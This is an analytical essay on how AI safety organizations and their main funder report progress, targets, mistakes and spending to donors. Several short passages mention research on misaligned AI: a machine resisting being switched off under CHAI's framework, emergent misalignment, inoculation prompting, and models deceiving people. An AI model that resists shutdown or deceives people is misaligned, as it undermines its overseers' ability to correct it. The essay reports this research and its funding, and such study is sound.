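80,000 Hours counted career changes and tried to estimate how much good each one did. Research centres mostly count what they produce, such as papers, graduates, talks and meetings with officials. These numbers are easier for readers to check, but they are weaker evidence that AI has become safer.

### CHAI and the hopes of its founding funder

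The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard textbook on AI, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in 2016. Its main funder, Open Philanthropy, explained its reasons in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016), a page about its grant of $5,555,550 over five years. It hoped a centre would draw more researchers into AI safety, help those already in the field do more and better work, and secure the subject's place in mainstream AI research.

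All of this is field-building. Open Philanthropy listed topics that CHAI might study, such as how machines could learn human values from text and video, but did not name any results it expected. It forecast a 50 percent chance that in two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with one or more of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. Both could happen without any progress on making AI safe.

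Russell and his staff published progress reports in 2020, 2022 and 2023.

| What Open Philanthropy hoped for in 2016 | What CHAI later reported |
|---|---|
| More researchers learn about AI safety and consider working on it | Workshop attendance rose from 30 in 2017 to 150 in 2020 and over 200 in 2023; just over half of the 2020 participants said they had significantly changed their work as a result |
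| Committed researchers do more and better work | 54 papers in the 18 months to December 2021; 32 in the 12 months to April 2023 |
| AI safety becomes part of mainstream AI | Papers at leading conferences, a new edition of a textbook that almost 1,500 universities use, and university posts for former students |

The first and third hopes seem to have come at least partly true. The paper counts are less informative. CHAI counted papers by all its researchers in the earlier period but only those by student researchers in the later one, and nobody knows how much the same people would have published without the grant.

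Some of the other counts overlap. Russell (2022) reported in *CHAI Progress Report* that six students had finished their doctorates and found jobs. One of the six had been a postdoctoral researcher, and the 2020 report had already featured two of the others for accepting the same jobs. CHAI also reused its 2020 introduction almost word for word, so the new report still described the centre's "first four years" when CHAI was more than five years old. The introduction mentions a "Future Plans" section that the table of contents doesn't list. These slips did no harm, but they suggest that CHAI did not expect anyone to base a funding decision on the report.

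### Did CHAI report any failures?

CHAI's research builds on what Russell calls a new model of AI. In the standard model, engineers give a machine a fixed goal. In the new one, the machine tries to give people what they want, but it is unsure what that is and learns about it from their behaviour. Such a machine should let people switch it off, because their wish to do so is evidence that it is about to do something they don't want.

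Russell (2020), in *Progress Report*, conceded that this was only a partial solution. A machine can still resist being switched off if it begins with bad assumptions and comes to believe, wrongly, that it knows exactly what people want. But the report's introduction said without qualification that machines built on these principles "allow themselves to be switched off". In 2022 CHAI reprinted that sentence and referred readers to the older report for details.

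This caveat is the closest CHAI came to reporting a setback. It listed many open problems in 2020, but those give donors a reason to fund more research, whereas an abandoned project makes them question what the last grant achieved. CHAI's accounts of its research describe no abandoned projects, though with about 30 graduate students and postdocs there must have been some.

CHAI's stated aim is to redirect AI research as a whole toward systems that are provably beneficial. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was bad news for that aim, since it set off a race to build ever larger systems that nobody can fully explain. In *Progress Report*, Russell (2023) warned about these systems and described how CHAI researchers had beaten a superhuman Go program with a strategy that would not fool a person. But he presented ChatGPT's release as an opportunity for CHAI to advise on regulation, and did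 not assess how much CHAI had redirected the field.

CHAI's claims about policy were bolder. It listed dozens of Russell's meetings with officials by date, which shows that he had access to them but not that they took his advice. It called his involvement "instrumental" in classifying recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see online, as high-risk in the European Union's AI Act. The Act was still under negotiation then, and the final version left social media recommender systems off the high-risk list. After a CHAI scientist co-wrote a brief in a US Supreme Court case, CHAI wrote that the Court had "ultimately agreed" that making platforms liable for their users' speech was the wrong way to regulate AI in media. But the Court declined to decide how the law that shields platforms from such liability applies to recommendations, and sent the case back on other grounds.

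CHAI was not running a fundraiser when it made these claims. Its hopes for future grants may have affected them, but people also tend to overrate the influence of their own work when no money is at stake.

### GovAI's tenth anniversary

GovAI researches AI policy and trains people for careers in it. In its annual report for 2021, GovAI described "a year of big changes". It had left the University of Oxford to become a nonprofit, its founder Allan Dafoe had become president, and Ben Garfinkel had become acting director.

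The report said that independence had made it easier for GovAI to hire, raise money and start programmes, but it did not explain why GovAI had left Oxford. GovAI had written in a separate announcement that Dafoe was taking a senior job at DeepMind, Google's AI company, that Oxford would not let him hold both posts, and that GovAI's status at the university depended on his. A reader asked how a group that studies the regulation of AI companies could have a co-leader who worked for one. GovAI replied that people with a clear conflict of interest would stay out of the decision, and it later published a policy.

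GovAI also removed a donor's name from the 2021 report after publishing it, because a reader had asked about the donor and the donor wanted to stay anonymous. GovAI confirmed only that the donor was a nonprofit whose money came from outside the AI industry.

| | 2021 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Raised $3.8 million for the coming years | Spent $11.9 million in the year |
| Publications listed | 31 | 28, plus 8 shorter pieces |
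| Other evidence | Seminars, talks and a new $15 million foundation that grew out of one paper | Fellows' careers, events, and advice to governments and companies |
| Main disruption | Leaving Oxford and changing director | Moving to London and growing quickly |
| Request for money | None; thanks to funders | Donation links without a target |

GovAI called 2025 its "most productive research year yet", although it listed fewer publications than in 2021. It may still be right, because most of the people who worked with GovAI in 2021 had jobs elsewhere, so the older list probably includes much work that GovAI did not pay for. Such counts are also a poor measure of productivity because in both years GovAI included works to which its staff had only contributed. A chapter of someone else's report counts as much as a study that took a researcher most of the year.

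GovAI's yearly plans are easier to check. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists plans for new teams and career programmes, more work for American policymakers and a new office that would become a hub for the field. The teams would cover risk management and threat assessment. A year later GovAI had the teams, the office, which is in London, and a first fellowship in Washington. It had also planned to study whether strict rules would drive AI companies to other countries, but no title in the 2025 list is obviously about that.

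Garfinkel opened GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) by writing that GovAI began ten years earlier with the premise, "speculative at the time", that AI would probably transform the world in the coming decades. The most impressive AI systems at that point played Go and Atari games. He wrote that AI is now changing how people write software and spend their days, so the question is what decision-makers can do about it.

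This is fair as history, and the founders deserve credit for acting on the idea early. But the premise was a forecast about AI, so its success shows their foresight rather than what GovAI has achieved since. Garfinkel also wrote that GovAI's work "has never been more important", but that isn't evidence of achievement either, because it would be just as true if the work had changed nothing in ten years.

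The ten years count from 2016, when a research group that preceded GovAI began at Yale. GovAI succeeded that group and an Oxford programme from 2017. According to GovAI's website, Dafoe founded it in 2018 within Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The 2025 report does not name Dafoe or explain the departure from Oxford, and it mentions the Future of Humanity Institute only in a staff member's biography.

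That institute closed in 2024, so Sandberg (2024) had no reason to make it look worth funding. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, he called its final report an "epitaph", promised to cover what the institute had learned, and warned that the account would be neither unbiased nor complete. Garfinkel did have a reason to make GovAI look worth funding, and he went straight from its founding premise to the present without describing any failed projects or changes of opinion. He could have compared GovAI's early recommendations with what governments and companies later did.

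### Epoch AI and the Center on Long-Term Risk ask for money

Two smaller groups combined a review of 2025 with an appeal for funds. Epoch AI (2026) published an "impact report" on January 16 and asked for $3 million. On December 4, Cook (2025) asked for $400,000 for the Center on Long-Term Risk in *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*. The center works on s-risks, its name for risks of extreme suffering.

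| | Epoch AI | Center on Long-Term Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Counts of outputs, readers and citations; testimonials; paying clients | Descriptions of research, and of follow-up work by AI companies |
| Finances | Raised $10.3 million and spent $5 million in 2025 | Wants 12 months of reserves |
| Use of new money | A more ambitious version of its plans | New researchers and a community coordinator |
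| Changes it reported | Independence from its fiscal sponsor (a nonprofit that had handled its legal and financial affairs) | Departure of two leaders; less community building |

Epoch reported more than a hundred outputs, most of them short. It published 38 brief data analyses and 40 newsletter issues, while its reports and papers fell by 30 percent to 14. It listed the fall alongside the increases, and explained that its readers were busy and the field was moving faster. Its website had 987,000 active users, over four times as many as in 2024. These figures are reasonable evidence of how well Epoch is doing, because its mission is to inform people.

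Two of the testimonials are more informative than a count of citations, although Epoch chose which replies to print. Muehlhauser, who once ran the Singularity Institute and now works at Coefficient Giving, wrote that staff there often used figures from Epoch's reports to estimate how soon advanced AI might arrive. Coefficient Giving also made a grant to Epoch in 2026. Rohin Shah, a CHAI graduate, wrote that Google DeepMind used a method it had developed with Epoch to understand its internal models.

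Epoch's need for the $3 million is harder to judge. It had raised about twice what it spent in 2025, though some of the $10.3 million may have been for later years. It also told donors it could use $10 million beyond the target. It did not state its reserves or its planned spending for 2026, which a donor would need to know to work out how it arrived at the target.

Epoch described its change of legal status as a gain in independence, and reported that it now publishes details of its funders, clients and conflicts of interest. In the impact report, it also stated that OpenAI had commissioned the newest set of problems for FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark. It did not mention the earlier problem that had made such disclosure pressing. In January 2025, one of its managers had admitted that Epoch should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the benchmark about OpenAI's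 part in paying for it.

Cook was more direct about disruption, calling 2025 "a year of significant transition" near the top of the appeal. Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director in January, and Cook and Mia Taylor took over as managing director and research director. Taylor left in August. Cook said that staff departures had "significantly affected" community building, and that the center had kept up only its essential functions. He did not say why people had left. He planned to hire a coordinator to rebuild this work, so the damage was also part of his case for donations.

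The center's main evidence was that other researchers had taken up its work. It had contributed to the discovery of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. It had also led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting. Developers explicitly ask for the bad behaviour during training, so that the model is less likely to learn to do it unasked. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had followed up on the emergent misalignment finding, and Anthropic had found that inoculation prompting worked.

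Much of the center's other research was private. The center was studying whether training a model on zero-sum games makes it spiteful, and when it would be safe to intervene against s-risks at all. Its supporters could not judge this work, just as MIRI's donors could not judge MIRI's after 2018. The center's fundraising target was lower than the $770,000 Clifton had asked for two years earlier, but like MIRI's, it depended partly on reserves.

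### Large funders and small donors

Open Philanthropy had provided over $17.1 million of CHAI's funding by June 2022, according to EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*. The two other funders listed there had given about $900,000 in total. GovAI also relies on large grants. One grant, of $2.8 million according to Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025), was equal to almost a quarter of GovAI's spending that year.

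A funder as large as Open Philanthropy does not have to rely on public reports. It learned from conversations with professors and students that CHAI could make more progress with more engineers, and it gave another nonprofit $250,000 to hire some. CHAI's reports leave out this sort of weakness. Open Philanthropy renewed CHAI's own grant in 2021, for a sum that eventually reached $11,955,246, but its short public note on the renewal did not give the result of the 2016 forecast.

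A centre whose main funder already knows its weaknesses can write its report for other readers. Prospective students, university administrators and government officials may care that Russell gave the BBC's Reith Lectures and received an honour from Prince William, but they have little use for an account of failed experiments. Small donors need information such as the fundraising target, the plan and whether the director has just left. They cannot ask privately, and might feel misled if they learned of a departure only after giving.

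This explanation fits CHAI and the Center on Long-Term Risk well. It fits GovAI and Epoch AI less well, since GovAI invites small gifts despite its large funders, and Epoch sells research to companies as well as seeking donations. CHAI had secure funding and no need to persuade small donors, but like 80,000 Hours in 2025, it published little about its weaknesses.

### What outputs can show about risk

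A list of outputs can show that a centre did the work it promised, and readers can judge the papers for themselves. Showing that the work reduced risk also requires evidence that someone used it, that they acted differently as a result, and that the change made a disaster less likely.

Inoculation prompting has come further along this chain than most of the work in these reports, because a leading AI company tested it and found that it helped. But Cook described some of Anthropic's work as concurrent. If Anthropic would have found the technique anyway, the center may only have made it available a little sooner.

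An output can also increase risk. Epoch's customers include investment firms and AI companies as well as governments, and a good test of mathematical ability is useful to a company trying to build a more capable model. Epoch's reader and citation counts would rise whether its work reduced risk or increased it.

It is possible to estimate risk. In a study for GovAI, Luca Righetti considered what would happen if AI helped many more science graduates to make dangerous viruses and plan attacks. He concluded that the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1%, or about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. The experts who reviewed his work gave similar central estimates but were very uncertain. GovAI could use the same method to estimate the value of a safeguard, and then consider how much its advice contributed to a company adopting one. In its annual report,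 GovAI described its advice but did not attempt this.

GovAI's training programmes would be easier to evaluate. In 2025 it received 18,000 applications for its three-month fellowship and took 81 fellows, or 74 according to the director's letter in the same report. About 60 percent of former fellows had a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. In a survey for the 2024 report, former fellows estimated on average that the fellowship had sped up their careers by a year and increased their impact by half. Similar answers led 80,000 Hours to overrate itself, and people selected from so many applicants would probably do well without the fellowship. GovAI has recently built a database of its alumni's careers. If it also tracked the applicants it narrowly rejected, it could find out how many of them reached similar jobs without the fellowship.

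## Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving: a funder reviews itself

MIRI, CFAR, 80,000 Hours, CHAI, GovAI and Epoch AI have all taken money from Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The funder has published an account of its own work for every year since 2015. For most of that time it had hardly any donors to persuade, because nearly all its money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave MIRI $10 million in 2026.

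Tuna and Moskovitz could find out how the year had gone without a public post. Both sat on Open Philanthropy's board, and they decide what happens to their money, since the organization only recommends grants. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024), its chief executive, Alexander Berger, recalled that in the early days staff got a grant approved by emailing Tuna.

Open Philanthropy reviewed itself partly out of habit. Its staff were GiveWell employees until 2017. GiveWell reviewed its 2016 work under the same heading of progress and plans, and in 2020 it called publishing its plans and reflecting on them a year later "our typical practice". Open Philanthropy's reviews also helped with recruiting. Most of them introduced new staff or described hiring plans, and by 2022 Open Philanthropy was offering $5,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate. Karnofsky, who led Open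 Philanthropy in those years, also hoped to advise other rich donors one day, and they would presumably want to see its track record.

### "Last year, we wrote"

In the reviews of 2016 to 2022, Karnofsky and later Berger quoted the previous year's goals and wrote what had happened underneath. For example, Karnofsky set the goals for 2016 in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* and graded them in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*.

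| Year | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | At least $10 million in grants for each of biosecurity, criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare | About $21 million, $20 million and $15 million |
| 2016 | Separate from GiveWell by the end of the year | Missed, then completed in 2017 |
| 2016 | Publish a summary of lessons from the history of philanthropy | Not published |
| 2017 | $70 million to $90 million for those three causes and AI together | About $95 million |
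| 2017 | Publish clearer views on dividing money between very different causes | A long update, with a warning that the work could take many years |
| 2018 | Internal reviews of the impact of grants in each major area | Two finished, neither of them public |
| 2019 | A much better idea of its impact in one or two areas | One major case study, kept internal |
| 2019 | Thorough drafts on one or two beliefs behind its priorities | Three drafts in late stages, all on whether AI might transform the world within decades |

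With this format, readers don't have to look for the original promise, and a missed goal is hard to leave out. But the goals themselves were weak, because most were amounts of money or pieces of internal work that Open Philanthropy could complete without improving anything in the wider world. In AI, its main aim for 2016 was to "lay the groundwork for more grantmaking in the future", which would have been hard to fail. It recommended about $11 million in AI grants that year, and Karnofsky wrote that he could not yet point to any "tangible impact" from them.

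Open Philanthropy planned to evaluate its own grants, but the effort dwindled. In March 2017, Karnofsky expected this work to be more productive in a year or two. *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* reported that staff had finished an internal review of the AI grants and might publish a summary, but Karnofsky's later reviews never mentioned one. *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* made evaluation a major priority and called for a new team to assess the grantmakers' own accounts with some independence. By *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, the team had one case study but no reliable method. Karnofsky explained that much of the evidence was unsuitable for publication because it came from frank conversations with grantees.

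He then wrote in *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* that Open Philanthropy had "temporarily deprioritized" evaluation, because of staff changes and because it wanted to look for new causes. The evaluation team does not appear in the next two years' reviews. Cotra's check of 80,000 Hours' plan changes suggests what such a team might have found.

In *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, Karnofsky and Berger set the last big goal in the old format, which was to roughly double their grants in 2022, from just over $400 million, and to triple them by 2025. A year later, in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, Berger reported just over $650 million in grants, at least $100 million short. He blamed a fall in the stock market that had cut the available assets almost in half, and he dropped the target for 2025. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, fairly close to the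 $1.2 billion that tripling would have meant. Berger did not mention the old target when he announced the total.

### Looking for other donors

In each of his reviews from 2017 to 2020, Karnofsky wrote that finding outside donors would remain a relatively low priority. That changed in 2024. Berger (2025) explained in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that Good Ventures was now close to spending at the rate its founders needed to give away their fortune within their lifetimes, so Open Philanthropy could start supporting other donors "in earnest". Other donors supplied about 15 percent of its funds in 2024 and about a fifth, over $200 million, in 2025. Berger invited inquiries from people who wanted advice on giving $1 million or more a year.

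The reviews changed at about the same time. In March 2024 Berger stopped quoting and grading the previous year's goals and wrote a section of lessons learned instead. That format lets an author leave out embarrassing goals that a full list would include. In the same review, Berger said that Howie Lempel, the interim head of grants on catastrophic risks, expected to develop a strategy for expanding those grants. A year later Berger introduced an almost entirely new leadership team. He did not mention Lempel or say what had become of the strategy, though he admitted that some parts of the organization still had no clear strategy. He also wrote that the turnover had taught him lessons about hiring and management, but did not say what they were.

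New donors also made the grants less visible. Open Philanthropy generally omits from its public database the grants it advises other donors to make, to avoid taking undue credit for them. Berger said in March 2025 that the database was giving an increasingly inaccurate picture and that he might retire it.

Meanwhile, Berger wanted his staff to do more "to tell our own story". Open Philanthropy changed its name partly to show that it now worked with many donors, and before the change the staff wrote a short summary of its biggest wins. Berger included the summary in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), where he said he had struggled for years to describe the track record crisply. No organization in the field has described in writing a more direct link between seeking donors and claiming progress.

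It doesn't explain everything, since the new format also coincided with a new chief executive and a much larger staff. And Berger kept criticizing his own organization. His longest discussion of its mistakes is from March 2024, when the search for donors was just beginning, and he admitted another large mistake a year later.

### Too few staff and too little money

Berger wrote in March 2024 that Open Philanthropy had hired too slowly for its work on global catastrophic risks, the category that includes AI. Its grants there had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022 while its grantmaking staff had only doubled, so each person was handling about three and a half times as much money. When public interest in AI surged, Open Philanthropy did not have enough people to pursue all the new opportunities.

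He gave two main reasons. The hiring process was careful and intense, and few people had experience in a field that other funders had neglected. He left out a simpler reason, which is that the shortage was partly a policy. In the old reviews, Karnofsky announced at the start of 2017 that he was not planning much expansion of the staff, and he wrote in his plans for 2020 that hiring would not be "a major focus for the coming year".

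The staff shortage has also been hard to fix. Open Philanthropy grew from about 110 people to nearly 150 during 2024, but its staff later wrote in *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they routinely finish hiring rounds with fewer recruits than planned. In his 2026 letter, Berger described the same ratio of money to people as a strength. He wrote that, compared with other funders of its size, Coefficient Giving moved more money and made many grants per employee, and that he was "proud of that combination".

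In March 2025 he wrote about technical AI safety research. Open Philanthropy had committed roughly $50 million to it in 2024, about half of it for tests of what AI agents can do. "In retrospect, I think that rate of spending was too slow," he wrote, adding that Open Philanthropy was now catching up. It had struggled to hire senior people and had failed to find someone to lead the work. It had been disappointed by the results of its earlier technical grants, and had been slow to see that better AI models were making such research more useful. For example, researchers could not directly study models deceiving people or resisting being switched off until models were able to do so.

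Neither Karnofsky nor Berger had said in earlier reviews that the technical grants were going badly, though they had never claimed the grants were going well. Berger mentioned the disappointment only to explain why Open Philanthropy had later given too little, and he did not say which grants had disappointed or why. Those details would have been useful to the new donors he was looking for.

Berger gave other examples of slowness. Open Philanthropy first considered lead poisoning in poor countries in 2019 but committed to working on it only in 2023, after a series of delays that had each seemed reasonable. Nobody had clearly been in charge of grants to protect AI models from theft. These are real mistakes, and he explained the lead delays in detail. But a funder that has given too little can correct the mistake by giving more, which is also what it wants its new donors to do. GiveWell made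 a similar point when it called a charity's shortage of money a quasi-failure.

### Wytham Abbey

Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, was a different sort of mistake, because Open Philanthropy later regretted spending the money. It had funded Effective Ventures, then the parent organization of 80,000 Hours, to buy the house for workshops and conferences and so avoid the cost and trouble of hiring private venues.

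According to Berger, the proposal arrived when Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX was promising enormous sums to the same causes. In hindsight, he said, Open Philanthropy had "very wrongly" expected FTX's charitable fund to eventually give away tens of billions of dollars. It lowered its standards because so much money seemed to be on the way. After FTX collapsed, it raised them again, and the house no longer met them. By March 2024 it had asked Effective Ventures to sell the house, as the two had agreed it could.

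Berger regretted that he had not objected to the grant when he was co-chief executive. He had seen no serious risk to Open Philanthropy itself, but had missed how easily people could mock the house as an "effective altruist castle" and how much this would hurt people who had nothing to do with buying it. He did not regret the grant merely because it fell below the new standard. If a funder's expected funding drops by half and none of its old grants look worse, he argued, it was being too cautious before.

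This is a thoughtful account, and Berger blamed himself by name. But critics had been mocking the purchase since late 2022, so he revealed nothing new. He had not mentioned it in his review of 2022, which came out five months after the criticism began. He also did not say what the house had cost. The old format would not have caught this mistake either, because no goal had covered such a purchase.

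### From no "tangible impact" to "jumpstarted the field"

Open Philanthropy's description of its work on AI became much bolder over nine years.

| Date | What it wrote about its AI work | Was it looking for other donors? |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | No "tangible impact" yet | Becoming interested |
| April 2019 | "Hints of impact" in two other causes; none claimed for AI | Low priority |
| March 2024 | Without it, policymakers would probably have been slower to act | Starting to |
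| March 2025 | Its early view of AI was "very prescient in hindsight" | Yes |
| March 2026 | It had "jumpstarted the field" | Yes |

The word "prescient" referred to a 2016 forecast by Karnofsky, who in 2012 had advised donors against giving to the Singularity Institute. He wrote that there was at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy uses "transformative AI" to mean AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

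This forecast is hard to score because the 20 years run until 2036 and "at least 10 percent" could mean any probability from 10 percent to near certainty. A Brier score for a single forecast is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. If transformative AI arrives in time, a forecast of exactly 10 percent would score 0.81, far worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 percent. If it does not, the 10 percent forecast would do better, scoring 0.01 against 0.25. Karnofsky deserves credit for taking the possibility seriously when few other funders did, and for acting on it, but that is a smaller achievement than predicting what happened.

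Berger also applied the word to Open Philanthropy's "investments in field-building", but a good forecast about AI does not show that the grants worked. In 2024 he had cited the British AI safety summit and an American executive order, to which some of its grantees had contributed, as examples of impact. Some of that impact had begun to reverse by March 2025, when he reported that the French had sidelined safety at a follow-up summit and that the US Senate's forums on AI had not led to any meaningful legislation that year. He called progress on policy "disappointing" and wondered whether safety advocates had overreached.

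The word "jumpstarted" is even more generous. By 2015, the Singularity Institute and its successor had existed for 15 years and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for ten. Open Philanthropy's $1.2 million AI grant that year went toward a research competition that the Future of Life Institute ran mostly with Elon Musk's money. The claim makes more sense as a description of scale. Open Philanthropy recommended $11 million in 2016, some of it for several years, which was almost five times MIRI's income that year.

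Berger's main example in the 2026 letter was MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. It received its first grant, of $250,000, in 2019, when it was still a side project. Its first regular group had five fellows. It now takes around 100 at a time and reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full time on AI safety. Berger disclosed in a footnote that his wife had joined the MATS staff in December.

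MATS is a good example of an early grant that grew, but Berger chose it in hindsight. His letter mentions none of the grants that Karnofsky had highlighted in 2016 and 2017, which went to CHAI, the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI, OpenAI and research groups in Montreal, Berkeley and Stanford. Open Philanthropy has always said that it expects many of its grants to fail and a few to succeed enough to justify the rest. Celebrating the successes is reasonable on that approach, but a donor also needs to know how much the funder spent on the failures.

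In the same letter, Berger admitted that he had at first doubted whether work on AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues believed. He had spent most of his time at the organization on global health and other causes. Each year he had half expected AI progress to slow down, but it had not. He was struck by "how much more accurate" people who expected AGI soon had been in their predictions than he had.

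The admission does not contradict the claim about jumpstarting the field, because Open Philanthropy made the early bets under Karnofsky, who left in April 2024, and Berger was the colleague who needed convincing. The admission also shows that some of Open Philanthropy's leaders were less sure of those bets than "prescient" implies. Berger deserves credit for disclosing this when he didn't have to. Doing so probably did him little harm, because by 2026 many people had been wrong in the same direction, and donors who had made their money at AI companies were likely to agree with his new opinion.

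### The grant to OpenAI

In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. The grant gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board, so part of its purpose was to influence how one developer behaved. The amount was nearly three times the total Open Philanthropy had recommended for AI the year before. OpenAI later released ChatGPT and set off the race that MIRI now wants governments to stop. Few people are better placed than the funder to judge whether the grant made OpenAI more careful, helped it grow, or made no difference.

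Karnofsky mentioned the grant in his review of 2017, in a single line about where the year's money had gone. It made up three quarters of the roughly $40 million in AI grants. It also had a large effect on that year's grades, because without it the four main causes would have received about $65 million, less than the $70 million to $90 million he had forecast. He may already have been counting on the grant when he made that forecast. He did not assess the grant, which was fair because it was only about a year old.

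Neither he nor Berger returned to it in the main text of any later review. Berger did mention OpenAI in March 2025, both as a user of tests that his grantees had built and as a developer whose models might soon help people make biological weapons.

In most years the omission of the OpenAI grant means little, because the reviews covered new grants and there were hundreds of them. It is harder to overlook in March 2025, when Berger marked Open Philanthropy's tenth anniversary and wrote that its early grants were old enough to show "material signs of our impact", and in 2026, when he devoted a section to early bets. The grant belonged in both pieces, either as a win or as a failure with a lesson surely more important than the one about Wytham Abbey.

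The effect of the grant is hard to work out and any verdict would start an argument, which is a likelier reason for the silence than the need for money. The silence began years before Open Philanthropy was looking for donors. Open Philanthropy had announced the grant publicly, and there is no sign that anyone tried to hide it. But a reader of all its reviews would not learn whether it considers its largest early bet on AI a good one.

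### Three figures for 2024

There are three different figures for how much Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2024. The newest is in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026.

| Published | What the figure covers | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Technical AI safety research projects | Roughly $50 million | | |
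| March 2026 | Technical AI safety giving | $46 million | $157 million | |
| September 2026 | Technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |

The two smaller figures are consistent, since $46 million is roughly $50 million. The largest covers more kinds of work, including field-building (training programmes such as MATS and courses for newcomers) and security (such as protecting AI models from theft). If all the technical grants fall inside the broader category, the rest of that category came to $122 million in 2024 and $194 million in 2025.

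All three figures can be correct, but they give different impressions of growth. Technical grants grew 3.4 times between 2024 and 2025, the broader category 2.1 times, and the rest of that category only 1.6 times. The narrow category suited Berger's account in March 2026 of how the technical team had recovered from its slow start, and the broad one suited Coefficient Giving's description in September of the size of the whole effort. Comparing the $46 million for 2024 with the $1 billion for 2026 mixes the two categories and suggests that spending had grown about 22 times, when it had grown about six times within the broad category.

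The broad figure puts Berger's self-criticism in context, because when he wrote that $50 million had been too little, Open Philanthropy was also giving more than twice that amount to training, security and similar work. It is unclear whether any of the three figures includes grants for AI policy.

These are also commitments, some of which will take years to spend. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving announced $68 million for Epoch AI over three years and more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two. If it counts each grant in full in the year the grant is made, as the word "committed" suggests, the total for 2026 includes money that these groups will spend in 2027 or later. The grant to Epoch is more than 20 times the $3 million that Epoch asked the public for in January.

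### A warning, then a billion dollars

In March 2026 Berger warned that Coefficient Giving's spending on AI might not "increase dramatically" that year. His grantmakers were short of time, and he preferred that they create new organizations that could use large sums later, rather than give more to existing ones immediately. Six months later, Coefficient Giving was on track to nearly triple its commitments in the broad category. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

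Berger had said only that growth might be slow and that he hoped it would not be, so his warning was not exactly wrong. But it would have misled a research group that planned its year around it. Together with the missed target for 2022, the warning suggests that Coefficient Giving is not good at predicting its own spending in either direction. The organization did not mention the warning in September, though the old format would have required quoting it.

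Coefficient Giving mostly changed how it made grants. In the spring, staff shortened their investigations and removed steps from the approval process. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The grants also became much larger. Coefficient Giving gave $160 million, its biggest AI safety grant so far, to Resolution, a new research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to start an institute.

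It gave two main reasons for the hurry. Transformative AI might arrive within a few years, and research groups should expand now to be ready for a possible wave of new donations. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, made a similar argument about future donors to explain why Coefficient Giving was also giving far more to global health.

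The first reason is a good one for anyone who shares the forecast. The second resembles the thinking behind Wytham Abbey, when Open Philanthropy lowered its standards because it expected billions from another funder. In March 2024 Berger had promised to avoid "the rashness and profligacy" of some funding in the FTX years. Coefficient Giving says it still turns down many good proposals and admits it does not know how much new money will come or when. Stan reported in September that the next wave, which could be $40 billion a year, depends on two AI companies going public.

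If the money does not arrive, the groups that expanded in anticipation of it will have larger payrolls and the same few funders. Coefficient Giving would then have to decide which of them to keep supporting. Its published record would offer limited help, because it stopped building the team meant to find out which of its grants had worked.

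## Independent reviews of AI safety charities

Cotra could question 80,000 Hours' success stories because she worked for one of its main funders. Other donors had to rely on volunteers who read the organizations' work and published their opinions. The most thorough was Larks, a pseudonymous contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum with a background in institutional investment. For each year from 2016 to 2021, Larks published a long review, best known as the "AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison". Unlike Karnofsky, whose 2012 critique dealt with one organization, Larks tried to cover the whole field.

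Larks compared the job to a securities analyst's: reading the year's papers, writing a short opinion of each, emailing the organizations a few simple questions, and comparing what each had produced with what it had spent. In an early edition, Larks admitted to having "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science", and so relied on judgment to make the comparison and decide where to donate. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute stood out because it produced so much on a budget about a tenth the size of others'.

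Larks relied mostly on public information, partly by choice, because readers could check it and inside information tends to favour the reviewer's friends. Larks also worried that funders who backed brilliant individuals would end up paying the best talkers, and preferred to look at past results.

Larks gave papers the most weight, because they are easier to measure than outreach and because Larks thought progress depended on convincing AI researchers. Larks tried to judge whether researchers with no interest in safety would have written each paper anyway. This rough estimate of counterfactual impact favoured MIRI, because few others were attempting the kind of mathematics it worked on.

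Larks's review understated CHAI's output because CHAI published far more than Larks could cover, while a group with a single report got full coverage. In 2021 Larks also thought that policy outreach to the general public probably did more harm than good. MIRI made such outreach a main part of its work from 2023, so donors who shared MIRI's new view would have had to discount Larks's opinion of it.

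The reviews also compared the finances of many organizations. Larks divided each organization's cash and pledges by its planned spending for the next year.

| Organization | Planned spending, 2022 | Cash and pledges, late 2021 | Years of reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | $1.75 million | $11 million | 6.2 |
| MIRI | $6 million | $30 million | 5.2 |
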